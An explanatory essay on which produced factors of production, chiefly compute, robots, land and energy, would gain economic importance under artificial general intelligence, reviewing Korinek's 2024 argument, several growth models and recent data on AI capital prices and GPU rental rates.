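# Which produced factors, such as compute, gain economic importance under artificial general intelligence

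## Korinek's question and his 2024 answer

Economists call any input that earns income for its owner, such as labor, land, machines or computing capacity, a factor of production. In today's rich economies, most income goes to workers because almost everything still takes human effort to produce. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any cognitive task a human can, would make production less dependent on human effort, and economists have begun to ask which factors would gain importance in labor's place. Candidates include robots, energy, land, minerals and compute, which is the computing capacity that chips and data centers supply for training and running AI.

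In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek argued that AGI would move the economy away from labor and toward factors that industry can produce, chiefly compute and robots. He wrote the paper for a conference on structural change held by the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, and the International Monetary Fund. Most of the paper concerns policy. He sketches the argument about factors in a few pages, using three short equations and a list of examples, and does not estimate how large any factor's share would become.

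Korinek is a professor at the University of Virginia who worked on financial crises until 2015, when he turned to AI. Hendrick (2025), in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*, reported his appointment to the Economic Advisory Council of the AI company Anthropic. The company hired him in March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and describes the arrangement as leave from his professorship. Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, reports that he heads Anthropic's research on transformative AI and co-directs a Virginia initiative on the same subject. Both the appointment and the job came after the 2024 paper, which acknowledges funding from his university, but they bear on his later work. In *Transformative AI*, the slides of a keynote at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) states that the views are his own and rest on research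 done at Virginia.

### Prices, quantities and shares

A factor's share of income is its price times the quantity in use, divided by total output. In a competitive market, the price comes from the factor's marginal product, the extra output from one more unit. A farm with one field and ten workers gains something from an eleventh, though less than from the tenth. The farmer keeps hiring as long as the next worker adds more than the wage, so under competition the wage and the marginal product converge.

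When a factor becomes more plentiful, its share of income rises if the elasticity of substitution is above one and falls if it is below one. This elasticity measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that firms use when the relative price of those inputs changes by one percent. Suppose compute per worker doubles. With an elasticity of 2, the price of compute relative to the wage falls by about 29 percent, so compute's income relative to labor's rises by about 41 percent. With an elasticity of one half, the relative price falls by 75 percent, so compute's income relative to labor's halves.

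### Three ages, three equations

Korinek divides economic history into three ages and gives each a production function, an equation that relates output Y to the inputs behind it. A stands for productivity, and F for some rule, which he leaves unspecified, by which inputs combine. The Malthusian age, before industry, has

Y = A F(T, L)

where T is land and L is labor. Land was the scarce factor and people were the reproducible one. Productivity hardly moved. Each additional person on the same land added less than the one before, and the population grew until labor's marginal product had sunk to subsistence, beyond which further growth meant hunger and death. Wages stayed at that floor. Land was far more valuable in relative terms than it is now, while "the marginal human was dispensable."

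In the industrial age the equation becomes

Y = A F(K, L)

with K for traditional capital such as factories and equipment. Firms could build more capital as technology advanced, but they could not build more workers, and the labor force grew slowly. Labor turned into the bottleneck. Output in advanced countries has grown about 20-fold since the Industrial Revolution, by Korinek's figure, and wages have risen in parallel with it.

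For the age of AGI he assumes that robots able to do any physical work arrive soon after AI able to do any cognitive work (he thinks the robots will probably take longer than five years). The equation is then

Y = A F(K, L + M)

where M stands for machines, in the form of compute and robots. Traditional capital and machines are both reproducible, and since machines do whatever people do, labor has in effect become reproducible too. No scarce factor of the old kind is left in the equation.

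The formula adds human labor, L, and machine labor, M, both measured in hours of human-equivalent work. Output depends only on their sum, so replacing an hour of human work with an hour of machine work leaves output unchanged. An extra hour of either therefore adds the same amount to output and, in a competitive market, has the same price. Korinek calls labor and machines "equally scarce," meaning that their prices match, whatever the quantities. If a robot and its software can do an hour of warehouse work for $4, no employer has a reason to pay a person more than $4 for it.

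He infers that wages will diminish as machines accumulate. The equation on its own supports a slightly weaker claim. Under constant returns to scale, where doubling every input doubles output, the marginal product of an hour of work depends on productivity and on the amount of traditional capital per hour of work, whether done by people or machines. Wages fall if machines grow faster than traditional capital. They need not fall if the two grow at the same rate, and rising productivity pushes them up. Labor's *share* of income, however, heads toward zero even if the hourly wage holds, because people supply an ever smaller part of L + M. Whether wages rise or fall depends on timing, which Korinek and the economist Donghyun Suh treat in a fuller model as a race between automation and capital accumulation.

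In *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI*, a lecture given a month after the paper, Korinek (2024) extends the scheme to an economy that ends up at Y = AK. Human work is a negligible part of the total, and the line between machines and other capital has blurred, so K covers all capital. In the industrial economy, extra capital brought diminishing returns because the number of workers to use it was limited. That limit no longer applies, so doubling capital doubles output. The Bank of England slides give the resulting interest rate as A minus the rate at which capital wears out, so the interest rate does not depend on how much capital already exists.

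### What industry can make more of

Whether that picture holds depends on which inputs are reproducible. Korinek's example for compute is Nvidia's Blackwell GB200 chip, which cost around $60,000 when he wrote, partly because the capacity to make such advanced chips was limited. He was "certain" that the same computing power would cost significantly less within a few years, and he expected robots, too, to be expensive at first and become cheaper as production expands.

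Economists call the income a factor earns beyond what is needed to bring it into use a scarcity rent. A chip shortage creates a temporary rent that lasts until new factories open, while land can earn one indefinitely. Korinek puts land first among the fixed factors, which he calls "irreproducible", and expects its value to rise as everything else multiplies. He thinks the scarcity could ease somewhat, since high land prices have encouraged builders to put up skyscrapers and might one day induce machines to settle beyond the Earth.

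Korinek also counts energy and raw materials, such as precious metals and rare earths, as fixed factors. He again expects technology to stretch the supply, for instance through nuclear fusion, and he speculates that matter, or equivalently energy, may be the last fixed factor in the universe. That very distant limit has little to do with whether copper or electricity will be expensive in the decade after AGI, and he gives no estimate for that decade.

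Two further entries are scarce because of people's preferences or laws. An original such as the Mona Lisa stays scarce despite nearly perfect copies because buyers value originality and the status it brings. Intellectual property is scarce by law. One person's use of an idea does not reduce what is left for others, and owners can charge for access only because of patents and copyrights. Korinek mentions life-saving medicines that cost almost nothing to make but that some patients cannot get because of patents. A legislature could end this kind of scarcity by changing a statute, which is not true of land, and he suggests that governments may want to reconsider the balance once AGI speeds up invention.

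### Post-scarcity and relative prices

Korinek developed these lists partly in answer to the idea, popular in Silicon Valley and rooted in *Star Trek* and the *Culture* novels, that AGI will bring a post-scarcity world in which everything people need is abundant and free, and prices or even money lose their purpose. He replies that in economics a good is scarce if its price is above zero, however much of it there is. By that standard, compute and robots could be very abundant and still scarce, because a chip training one system cannot be used for anything else at the same time. Society would still have to choose how to use them, as it now has to choose between spending a hundred million dollars on training an AI model and spending it on relieving hunger.

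Korinek also responds to a related claim, which he attributes to OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman among others, that AGI will make the price of everything fall dramatically. He answers that how an economy allocates its resources depends on relative prices, which cannot all fall. Say a chip and a small plot of land each cost $60,000. If the chip drops to $6,000 and the plot to $30,000, both are cheaper in dollars, but the plot now costs five chips instead of one. He thinks computers, robots and human labor could become cheaper relative to housing, energy and food.

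This is logically correct, but the optimists could mean that goods will become cheaper relative to people's incomes. That can happen to all goods at once, and over the industrial age it broadly did. The claim then depends on incomes, and wages are among the prices that Korinek expects to fall. A person who lives off wages alone could find that computing costs almost nothing while rent takes more hours of work than before. Someone who owns land or machines would fare differently.

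### What "importance" can mean

Korinek asks which production factors "will grow in importance" but does not define importance. It could mean how much of a factor the economy uses, what one unit of it costs, or what share of income its owners receive. These measures can move in different directions. Suppose the price of a unit of compute halves while its use triples. Compute becomes more important by quantity and less important by price, and spending on it rises by 50% (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). If the price and use of all other inputs stay the same, compute's share of income also rises, which implies an elasticity of substitution of about 1.6. If total income doubles instead, compute's share falls by a quarter, even though its owners receive 50% more.

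Korinek's own examples mix these senses. The Malthusian landowner mattered because land was expensive. The Blackwell chip is supposed to matter more as it gets cheaper, which makes sense only if importance means quantity, or if use grows fast enough to outweigh the fall in price. Recent history supports the second reading. In his section on technology, Korinek calculates that the compute used to train leading AI systems has grown 16-fold every two years while chips only doubled in efficiency, which implies an 8-fold rise in spending. Those figures cover training before AGI, and the trend may not last. The AGI equation gives a partial answer for the period afterward. It treats machines as a perfect substitute for labor, so the income of machines rises relative to that of workers as the number of machines grows. Their income relative to that of traditional capital depends on F, whose form he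 doesn't specify.

Labor's share of income can fall sharply while the total amount workers earn barely changes. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, modeled an extreme case in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and labor's share of US income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, points out that output in that case is about 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, so workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned anyway (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60). Individual workers can still lose income, since nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in the same scenario.

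### Do fixed factors still bind?

These distinctions help locate a tension in the 2024 paper. Discussing the AGI equation, Korinek writes that there are "no more bottlenecks to output growth in the form of fixed factors." A few pages later he describes fixed factors as "bottlenecks for the expansion of output" and includes land, energy and matter among them. The two passages are strictly consistent because the first is conditional on all factors being reproducible, but the equation meets that condition only because he left land out. Land was included for the Malthusian age and dropped for the industrial age, when economists got used to counting it as a kind of capital. Writing Y = A F(K, L + M, T) would restore land as T, and growth would then depend on how easily machines can substitute for it.

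By June 2026 Korinek was describing a different bottleneck. His Bank of England slides repeat the three ages, with capital and labor both reproducible in the last, but add that the price of machine-made goods falls steadily while inputs such as the "human touch" hold back the human economy. The 2024 paper had already listed jobs that might survive AGI because customers want a person, among them therapy, childcare, sport and religious office. In those services an hour of machine work does not replace an hour of human work, so the two can't simply be added together, and labor behaves like a fixed factor rather than a reproducible one.

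Energy is the hardest factor to classify. The lecture slides list it as irreproducible without qualification, but companies can build power plants and solar panels much as they build chips. What they can't produce is more gas fields or more sunlight reaching the Earth. The price of electricity therefore includes both a return on equipment and a rent on fuel and sites, and more construction can lower only the return on equipment. A spike in that price may only reflect slow construction, just as the price of the Blackwell chip partly reflected limited factory capacity.

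Compute also combines produced and fixed factors, because a data center occupies land and runs on electricity. Suppose some amount of computing costs $100, with $80 for equipment and $20 for fuel and land. If the equipment cost falls to $20 and the other costs don't change, the fixed factors rise from a fifth of the total cost to half.

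## What growth models predict for compute, labor and fixed factors

Korinek left the function F unspecified in 2024, and without it nobody can calculate how income would be divided among compute, other capital, land and workers. Growth models that specify this function give widely different results. In one, almost all income goes to the owners of compute. In another, the owners of machines of every kind eventually receive almost no income, because a few tasks still need people.

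### An economy of compute and labor

The largest share for compute appears in work by a Yale economist, Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*. He describes every type of work with the same equation:

X = L + Q/α

X is the amount of work done, L is the human labor that goes into it, and Q is the compute. The parameter α is the amount of compute needed to do the work of one unit of labor, so it might be low for bookkeeping and very high for plumbing. Restrepo assumes that under AGI α is finite for every type of work and that the total supply of compute grows without limit. For physical work, he treats Q as a bundle of compute and the energy that runs machines, so his results for "compute" include some of that energy.

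Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless the amount of that work, or the value of an extra unit of it, also does. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded. His examples of bottleneck work include feeding people, producing energy and advancing science. For supplementary work, he suggests hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics.

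Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. If they did only some of it, their part would keep growing while the human part stayed fixed. An extra hour of human work would then become increasingly valuable, until it was worth using compute for that work too. Some supplementary work may stay human because automating it would cost more than it is worth.

From then on, a person who does an hour of bottleneck work frees the compute that would otherwise have done it. If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

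Y = A(Q + H)

where A is the output from one more unit of compute and H is human compute, the amount it would take to replace the whole workforce. Workers together earn A × H. Dividing by output gives their share:

labor share = H / (Q + H)

This fraction is an upper limit when some work is supplementary. People who do that work earn less than the cost of the compute that could replace them, since otherwise firms would automate it.

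Restrepo cites estimates of the brain's computing power that range from 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second. At the lower figure, 10 billion people have a combined computing power of 10^26. Labor's share can then be at most 50 percent when Q, the capacity of the world's computers, is 10^26, and at most about 1 percent when Q is 10^28. Restrepo puts current capacity at about 10^21, so Q would have to grow 100,000-fold to reach the 50 percent mark. If Q doubled every year, that would take about 17 years, and the limit would fall to 1 percent less than seven years later.

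Brains are only a stand-in here. H depends on how much compute an AI needs to do a person's job, and better algorithms reduce that amount. If every α halved, H would halve and A would double. Wages would stay the same, but labor's share would fall as much as if the stock of compute had doubled.

In this model, compute gains importance through its quantity and its share of income, but its price settles at A however much of it exists. Wages settle at a positive level because human work frees compute for other uses. Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, since workers could otherwise withdraw into a zone without AI and produce as they used to. He concedes that this argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for land or energy, but maintains that the combined income from wages and such scarce inputs would still rise.

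Restrepo has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. Korinek is an editor of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the volume for which Restrepo wrote the chapter.

All of this assumes that compute keeps growing. Restrepo does not model what chips and data centers cost to build, so compute's near-100 percent share is a gross figure, before the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. He also does not ask whether investors would find it worthwhile to keep adding compute. In *Discussion*, a comment on the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) urge economists to model the production of compute for this reason. They point out that annual improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar slowed from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013. Those figures are weak evidence about AI chips because they are old and cover general-purpose processors, but labor's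 share of income still depends on whether compute keeps growing. If compute stopped growing at 10^26, labor could keep up to half of all income indefinitely.

### Adding land and minerals

Thompson and colleagues also doubt that doubling compute and labor would double output, because neither can make more rare earth minerals. Restrepo's results would require AI to replace materials, space and energy as well as people. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, had already worked out a case in which some inputs are irreplaceable:

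Y = A(K + L)^a T^(1−a)

K now covers every reproducible factor, including compute and robots, and T stands for the fixed ones. The equation applies once labor is no longer scarce. This happens when so few tasks still require people that some workers take jobs machines could do, at wages no higher than the cost of using the machines.

With a = 0.9, the fixed factor receives 10 percent of income, and capital and labor divide the other 90 percent in proportion to their quantities. If L is 1 and K is 9, capital receives 81 percent and labor 9 percent. If K rises to 99 while L stays at 1, capital receives 89.1 percent and labor 0.9 percent.

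Prices move more than these shares suggest. Between the two points, output and the rent on each unit of land or minerals both rise about eightfold, while the hourly wage and the return on each unit of capital both fall by about 21 percent. In Restrepo's economy the wage and the return on capital would not fall, because only people are in fixed supply. Here land and minerals are fixed too, so the return on capital keeps falling until it just covers depreciation and compensates investors for waiting. Investors then stop adding to the capital stock, and growth ends unless technology improves.

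Korinek and Suh simulated this economy with a 10 percent share for the fixed factor and a steady pace of automation that never reaches every task. Wages peak after about 10 years, and labor loses its scarcity after 25 years. In their main model, which has no fixed factor, wages rise forever under the same slow automation. Wages can keep up with automation only if capital accumulates fast enough, and the fixed factor discourages investment by reducing the return on each further addition to capital.

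The fixed factor's share stays at 10 percent only because Korinek and Suh chose a function with an elasticity of substitution of one between T and everything else. With other elasticities, the tenfold rise in K + L changes that share a great deal:

| Situation | Capital, including compute | Labor | Fixed factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: K = 9, L = 1 | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| K = 99, elasticity 2 | 95.6% | 1.0% | 3.4% |
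| K = 99, elasticity 1 | 89.1% | 0.9% | 10% |
| K = 99, elasticity 0.5 | 46.9% | 0.5% | 52.6% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the ratio of the fixed factor's income to all other income rises tenfold, from one ninth to ten ninths, which gives the fixed factor about 53 percent of the total. Another tenfold rise in K + L would raise that share to 92 percent. Labor receives about 1 percent or less in every case, so this elasticity mostly determines how income is divided between the owners of machines and the owners of land and minerals.

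Rents on fixed factors such as land also depend on consumer demand. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models people who buy an automated good and a good in fixed supply, and finds that rents on the fixed good rise only if total spending on the automated good falls. If cars become cheap and people buy about as many as before, the money they save can bid up land. If they buy so many more cars that their total spending on cars rises, land rents fall. The paper is a draft written with heavy use of AI, and a person has yet to do a final check of its proofs, but its condition is a useful reason to doubt that cheap machines must make land expensive.

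### Compute while it is still scarce

K includes compute along with all other capital. Korinek and Suh separate the two in an extension where capital is specific, meaning that equipment built for one kind of task cannot move to another. If a breakthrough suddenly makes a batch of tasks automatable before anyone has built the compute to run them, people still do all of this work. The first unit of compute therefore replaces a worker and earns a return equal to that worker's wage, which is well above the return on ordinary capital.

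All new investment therefore goes into compute. As the stock of compute grows, wages and the return on compute fall together because people and machines compete for the same tasks. At a first threshold, the last people leave those tasks. Wages then start to recover because workers do only what machines can't, and the additional compute makes that work more valuable. The return on compute drops sharply, and at a second threshold it equals the return on ordinary capital. After that, investors spread their money across all types of equipment.

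Compute's return is highest at the very beginning, when its share of income is close to zero because hardly any of it exists. Between the two thresholds, the share shrinks as the stock grows, because Korinek and Suh assume an elasticity of substitution below one between tasks. High profits on chips during a shortage are therefore a poor guide to compute's share of total income after AGI. Korinek and Suh allow that the adjustment may last a long time, and another breakthrough could restart it.

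Song reaches a compatible result from the demand side. Chips earn rent only while their capacity is a binding constraint, so even a fixed stock may lose its rent if better software raises each chip's output enough to meet demand.

### Tasks that machines can't do

Restrepo's prediction for labor depends on α being finite for every type of work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025), a short preprint, drops that assumption for physical work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that perception and movement, which people find easy, take far more computation than logic, which people find hard. Bara supposes that machines can never do some essential physical task, and that physical and cognitive work combine with an elasticity of substitution of one. Labor's share of income then equals the weight of physical work in production, no matter how much compute there is. If machines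 can do the task but need an enormous amount of compute, labor's share eventually falls to zero.

The long-run outcome can take decades to arrive. In Bara's numerical example, physical work takes ten million times as much compute as cognitive work, and labor holds half of all income from about year 12 to year 92. This assumes compute grows by only 22 percent a year. If it doubled annually, machines would start doing physical work after about 27 years. Bara's table also puts labor's share at zero by year 100, but Restrepo's formula gives a ceiling of 17 percent for that year, so the decline is more gradual than in the example.

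When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, it matters far more whether some tasks can never be automated or are just very expensive to automate. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) sets this elasticity at 0.3, so the scarcest tasks limit total output. If machines take over every task within a finite time, capital's share of income rises to 100 percent. If 3 percent of tasks can never be automated, capital's share falls to zero, because machines become so plentiful that another one adds almost nothing, and nearly all income goes to the people doing the remaining tasks. If the human part of the work shrinks toward zero but never reaches it, capital keeps about 36 percent of income.

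These three outcomes are very different, but growth is nearly the same in all of them for about 75 years if machines keep improving at their historical pace. Observers could therefore watch automation for decades without learning which case they were in. If all machines improved as fast as computers have, the cases would diverge much sooner, and growth would explode before 2060 unless humans still did some essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary. They measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic."

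Their calculations also show that a factor can be widely used and still receive a small share of income. If machines became infinitely good at half of the work that people now do, output would rise by less than 20 percent, and the share of income paid for that work would fall to zero. A milder version of this has already happened with computers. Jones charts information technology in slides from Stanford (2026) at roughly 3 to 4.5 percent of US value added since 1985, with falling prices offsetting much of the growth in use.

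Society could also choose to keep some tasks human. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs" such as priest or judge, which people might reserve for humans long after machines could do them. In one of their simulations, a government slows automation from year 14 onward to keep wages growing. This works, but output eventually becomes only a small fraction of what full automation would have made possible.

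### Goods that people want from people

It is hard to name a physical task that no machine could ever perform. The jobs Korinek listed in 2024, where customers want a person, are stronger candidates for permanently human work. In sport, as Thompson and colleagues note, the athletes' struggle is part of what spectators pay to see. Restrepo answers this kind of argument by imagining an AI therapist that matches the world's best, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and suggests that with enough compute it might make up for its lack of humanity. That seems plausible for therapy, where the patient wants to get better, but less plausible for a marathon, where spectators want to see people struggle.

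The economist Philip Trammell examines how far such preferences could support labor's share in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). His example is a consumer whose satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of goods valued because people make them. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction, human-made goods at most 1. Labor looks unimportant, but prices depend on what one more unit is worth, and the worth of another machine-made good collapses once people have plenty. Hold L at 1 and suppose that people spend everything on these two kinds of goods. Labor's share is 9 percent when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10. As K grows further, the share approaches 100 percent.

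In Trammell's model, machines can build more machines without human help, but consumers still want some things from people. Machines can then multiply very quickly, which makes labor relatively scarcer. Standard growth models tend to miss this possibility because they treat output as a single good that serves equally well for consumption and investment.

He nevertheless expects labor's share to fall toward zero. Natural resources, beaches and historical artifacts will stay scarce, as human performances will. Mining alone accounts for 1.2 percent of US GDP, while all wages in arts, entertainment and recreation account for less than 0.6 percent. Human-made goods also take time to enjoy. A concert takes up an evening, and as the alternatives improve, people may turn down even a free ticket.

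Trammell emphasizes new products. In his formula, the satisfaction from machine-made goods can never exceed 10, but inventions keep raising such limits. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, unable to foresee cars and smartphones, could have predicted that people would tire of more horses and yurts and spend nearly everything on singers. He draws a similar lesson from Coca-Cola's original drink, whose share of US soda sales fell from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent as rival drinks multiplied. Finally, the rich may compete for status by hiring people, but they can also compete by owning companies, and those who prefer owning companies will end up with more and more of the wealth.

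Trammell admits that his arguments vary in rigor, and they do not all favor the same owners. Scarce beaches and minerals would raise the income of owners of fixed factors, while a continual supply of new machine-made products would raise the income of owners of compute and robots. The argument from new products is also less one-sided than the soda example suggests, because people invent new human-made goods as well. A sport or style of performance that does not exist yet could attract spending too.

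## What has been measured about compute, energy and the labor share

Growth models disagree about compute's future share of income largely because they assume different elasticities of substitution. Economists have begun to estimate these elasticities for AI, but the data cover a short period and have gaps. Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, treat AI equipment as a separate kind of capital in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* and estimate its price, quantity and place in the production function.

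### The price and stock of AI capital

A new chip often costs more than its predecessor but does far more work, so list prices are a poor guide to the cost of computing. Luduvice and Pinheiro correct for this by regressing the release prices of about 50 AI chips on speed, memory, power draw and year of release. The year terms give a price index for a chip with fixed characteristics. With 2019 set to 1, the index fell from 10.7 in 2013 to 0.34 in 2024, a drop of 97 percent, or about 27 percent a year. The equivalent index for information and communication equipment fell by 77 percent in the boom of 1990 to 2001.

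They then build up a stock year by year, starting from zero in 2012:

Q(this year) = (1 − 0.156) × Q(last year) + I

The stock of AI capital is calculated by adding new investment, adjusted for chip quality, and subtracting 15.6 percent of the existing stock each year for depreciation. In 2019 dollars, the stock grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024, when it was still worth less than 5 percent of the US stock of structures.

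Those figures measure quantity. The price per unit fell about 85 percent over the same six years, so the stock's value at each year's prices rose only about sixfold, from roughly $34 billion to $212 billion. That increase is still unusual compared with the 1990s boom, when the quantity of information and communication equipment also rose almost sixfold but its value rose only about 35 percent because prices fell nearly as fast. However, AI capital started from almost nothing, which makes any growth rate look larger.

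The estimate of the stock is much less certain than the price index because it relies on investment figures instead of a count of chips. These figures come from Stanford's AI Index and cover money flowing into AI companies, including through acquisitions and share offerings. Some of that money pays salaries, and acquisitions transfer existing assets without adding chips. The figures also exclude chips that companies like Google buy with their own profits.

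### An elasticity just below one

Luduvice and Pinheiro's production function combines AI capital with a bundle of college-educated labor and ordinary equipment. They choose seven parameters so that a set of economic conditions holds, on average, in annual US data from 1963 to 2024. One condition concerns the pay of graduates relative to other workers. Another requires AI capital and structures to earn investors the same return after depreciation and price changes.

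The resulting elasticity between AI capital and the bundle is 0.89. The conditions specific to AI apply only from 2013, which leaves 11 annual observations. The chip series was too short to use, so Luduvice and Pinheiro substitute the official stock of computers and peripherals, and 0.89 therefore describes computers in general as much as AI. Resampling the data gives a range of 0.76 to 0.95, although they skipped values very close to one in their numerical search, where the formula is hard to compute.

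Suppose the price of AI capital halves while all other prices and the weights in the equation stay the same. Firms then use 2^0.89 ≈ 1.85 times as much AI capital relative to other inputs, so relative spending on it changes by a factor of 0.5 × 1.85 ≈ 0.93, a fall of about 7 percent. Cheaper chips alone would therefore slightly reduce AI's share of income. The share can rise only through new uses, which enter the equation as a larger weight on AI.

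That weight is currently 2.4 percent, so AI capital receives 2.4 percent of the income of the bundle that includes it, or 1.3 percent of output in the full model. Luduvice and Pinheiro simulate doubling the weight, halving the price of AI capital, and doing both at once. The last column below follows from their results, since the rent on a unit of AI capital halves when its price does.

| Permanent change | AI capital | Output | AI's share of output |
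|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.3% |
| Price halves | +89% | +1.0% | 1.2% |
| Weight doubles | +81% | −1.9% | 2.4% |
| Both | +245% | 0.0% | 2.2% |

Output falls when the weight doubles because production then relies more on a scarce input and less on abundant graduates and equipment. This is hard to accept as a forecast of wider AI use, because a firm can choose not to adopt a new use of AI that it expects to reduce its output. The result fits better with a case Luduvice and Pinheiro also mention, in which chief executives push for broader adoption.

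The growth of the stock is hard to explain with an elasticity of 0.89 unless new uses were very important. At that elasticity, the 85 percent price fall between 2018 and 2024 should have cut spending on AI relative to other inputs by about 19 percent, but the value of the stock rose sixfold. An elasticity of about 2 would explain the same rise without new uses, leaving aside growth in the rest of the economy. If the elasticity is 2, every further price cut raises AI's share, but if it is 0.89, the share stops rising when new uses run out.

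AGI would greatly expand the uses of computers, and it would probably change the elasticity of substitution as well. Korinek's AGI equation treats machines and people as perfect substitutes, which means an infinite elasticity. An estimate from years when computers could not do most of what graduates do cannot rule that out. Even without AGI, existing data may understate how far firms will eventually respond to cheap AI. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Software Eating the World?* that firms first have to reorganize their work, and that elasticities measured during that period are too low.

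### Compute and researchers in AI companies

AI companies already spend heavily on both researchers and compute, so their choices offer another way to estimate substitution. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic equation is

ln(Q/L) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

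where Q is research compute, L the number of employees, w the wage, r the rental price of compute and σ the elasticity of substitution. They estimate σ at 2.58, which makes compute and researchers easy substitutes.

Researchers may need experiments close in size to their company's largest models, which keep growing. When Whitfill and Wu use near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute as the input, their estimate of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and that input drops to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

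Labs spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. The elasticity of substitution this implies between compute and researchers depends on how compute is measured. Raw compute became cheaper relative to researchers, so the growing share implies an elasticity above one. If compute is measured in near-frontier experiments, it became more expensive relative to researchers, because training runs grew faster than compute prices fell, and the growing share implies an elasticity below one.

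Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The labs do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. According to a later estimate, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the results, but a change in the ratio over the decade would.

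No better estimate has appeared since. In September, a review by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), called the earlier findings inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu were among its authors. The review suggests that labs could give teams random amounts of labor and compute, or, more cheaply, ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still cited the 2025 paper for the possibility of a compute bottleneck.

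Owners of compute stand to gain under either estimate, since AI researchers run on chips too. The elasticity matters more for the pace of research. If it is near zero, a lab with a million AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of compute to test their ideas. At 2.58, the extra researchers could compensate by designing better or smaller experiments.

### Who collects the scarcity rents

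Korinek and Suh's model of specific capital predicts that the return on compute starts high and falls as the stock grows. So far, rental prices have risen even as the stock has grown. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. The price of a one-year contract for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Most of the industry had expected the price to fall because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips compute more cheaply.

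SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells price data and helps arrange rentals, so it has some interest in reporting a shortage. Other sources also show rising prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of actual H100 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price at $3.53. The indexes use different methods, so the rise from $2.35 to $2.74 is only approximate.

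Korinek predicted in 2024 that computing power would get cheaper. That matched a decade of falling quality-adjusted purchase prices, but the rent on the same chip has risen since late 2025. He could still be right over a longer period, once manufacturers can make more advanced processors and memory.

Rental price trends also differ by the age of the chip. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks median advertised prices for three groups of chips. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the price of chips released before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour. Chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, and those from 2024 onward rose from $2.12 to $5.45. The mix of models on offer changes from month to month, so part of the increase for the newest group reflects better chips.

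The largest visible profits go to Nvidia, which designs the chips. In November 2026 Xinhua reported, in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, that the company had quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion, or about 56 cents of profit per dollar of sales. Some of this profit is a return on past research and on patents and software, which are scarce by law in Korinek's sense, and nobody has separated that return from the rent due to limited production. A company that buys chips at Nvidia's prices has already paid that profit, whatever its source, and earns a rent of its own only if rental prices later turn out higher than it expected.

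That is what happened to owners of H100s. SemiAnalysis counts rental companies with many H100s and short contracts among the main winners, because they can reprice soonest. Memory makers also gained, as contract prices for two common types of memory were on track to reach four to five times their year-earlier level in the first quarter of 2026.

Sellers of AI services have had less pricing power. Paid use of large models rose 79 percent from October to November 2026 while the average price fell 39 percent, so spending grew by only 8 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Customers switching to cheaper models could account for part of the price drop. Chip rents rose in the same month.

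### Electricity's part in the cost

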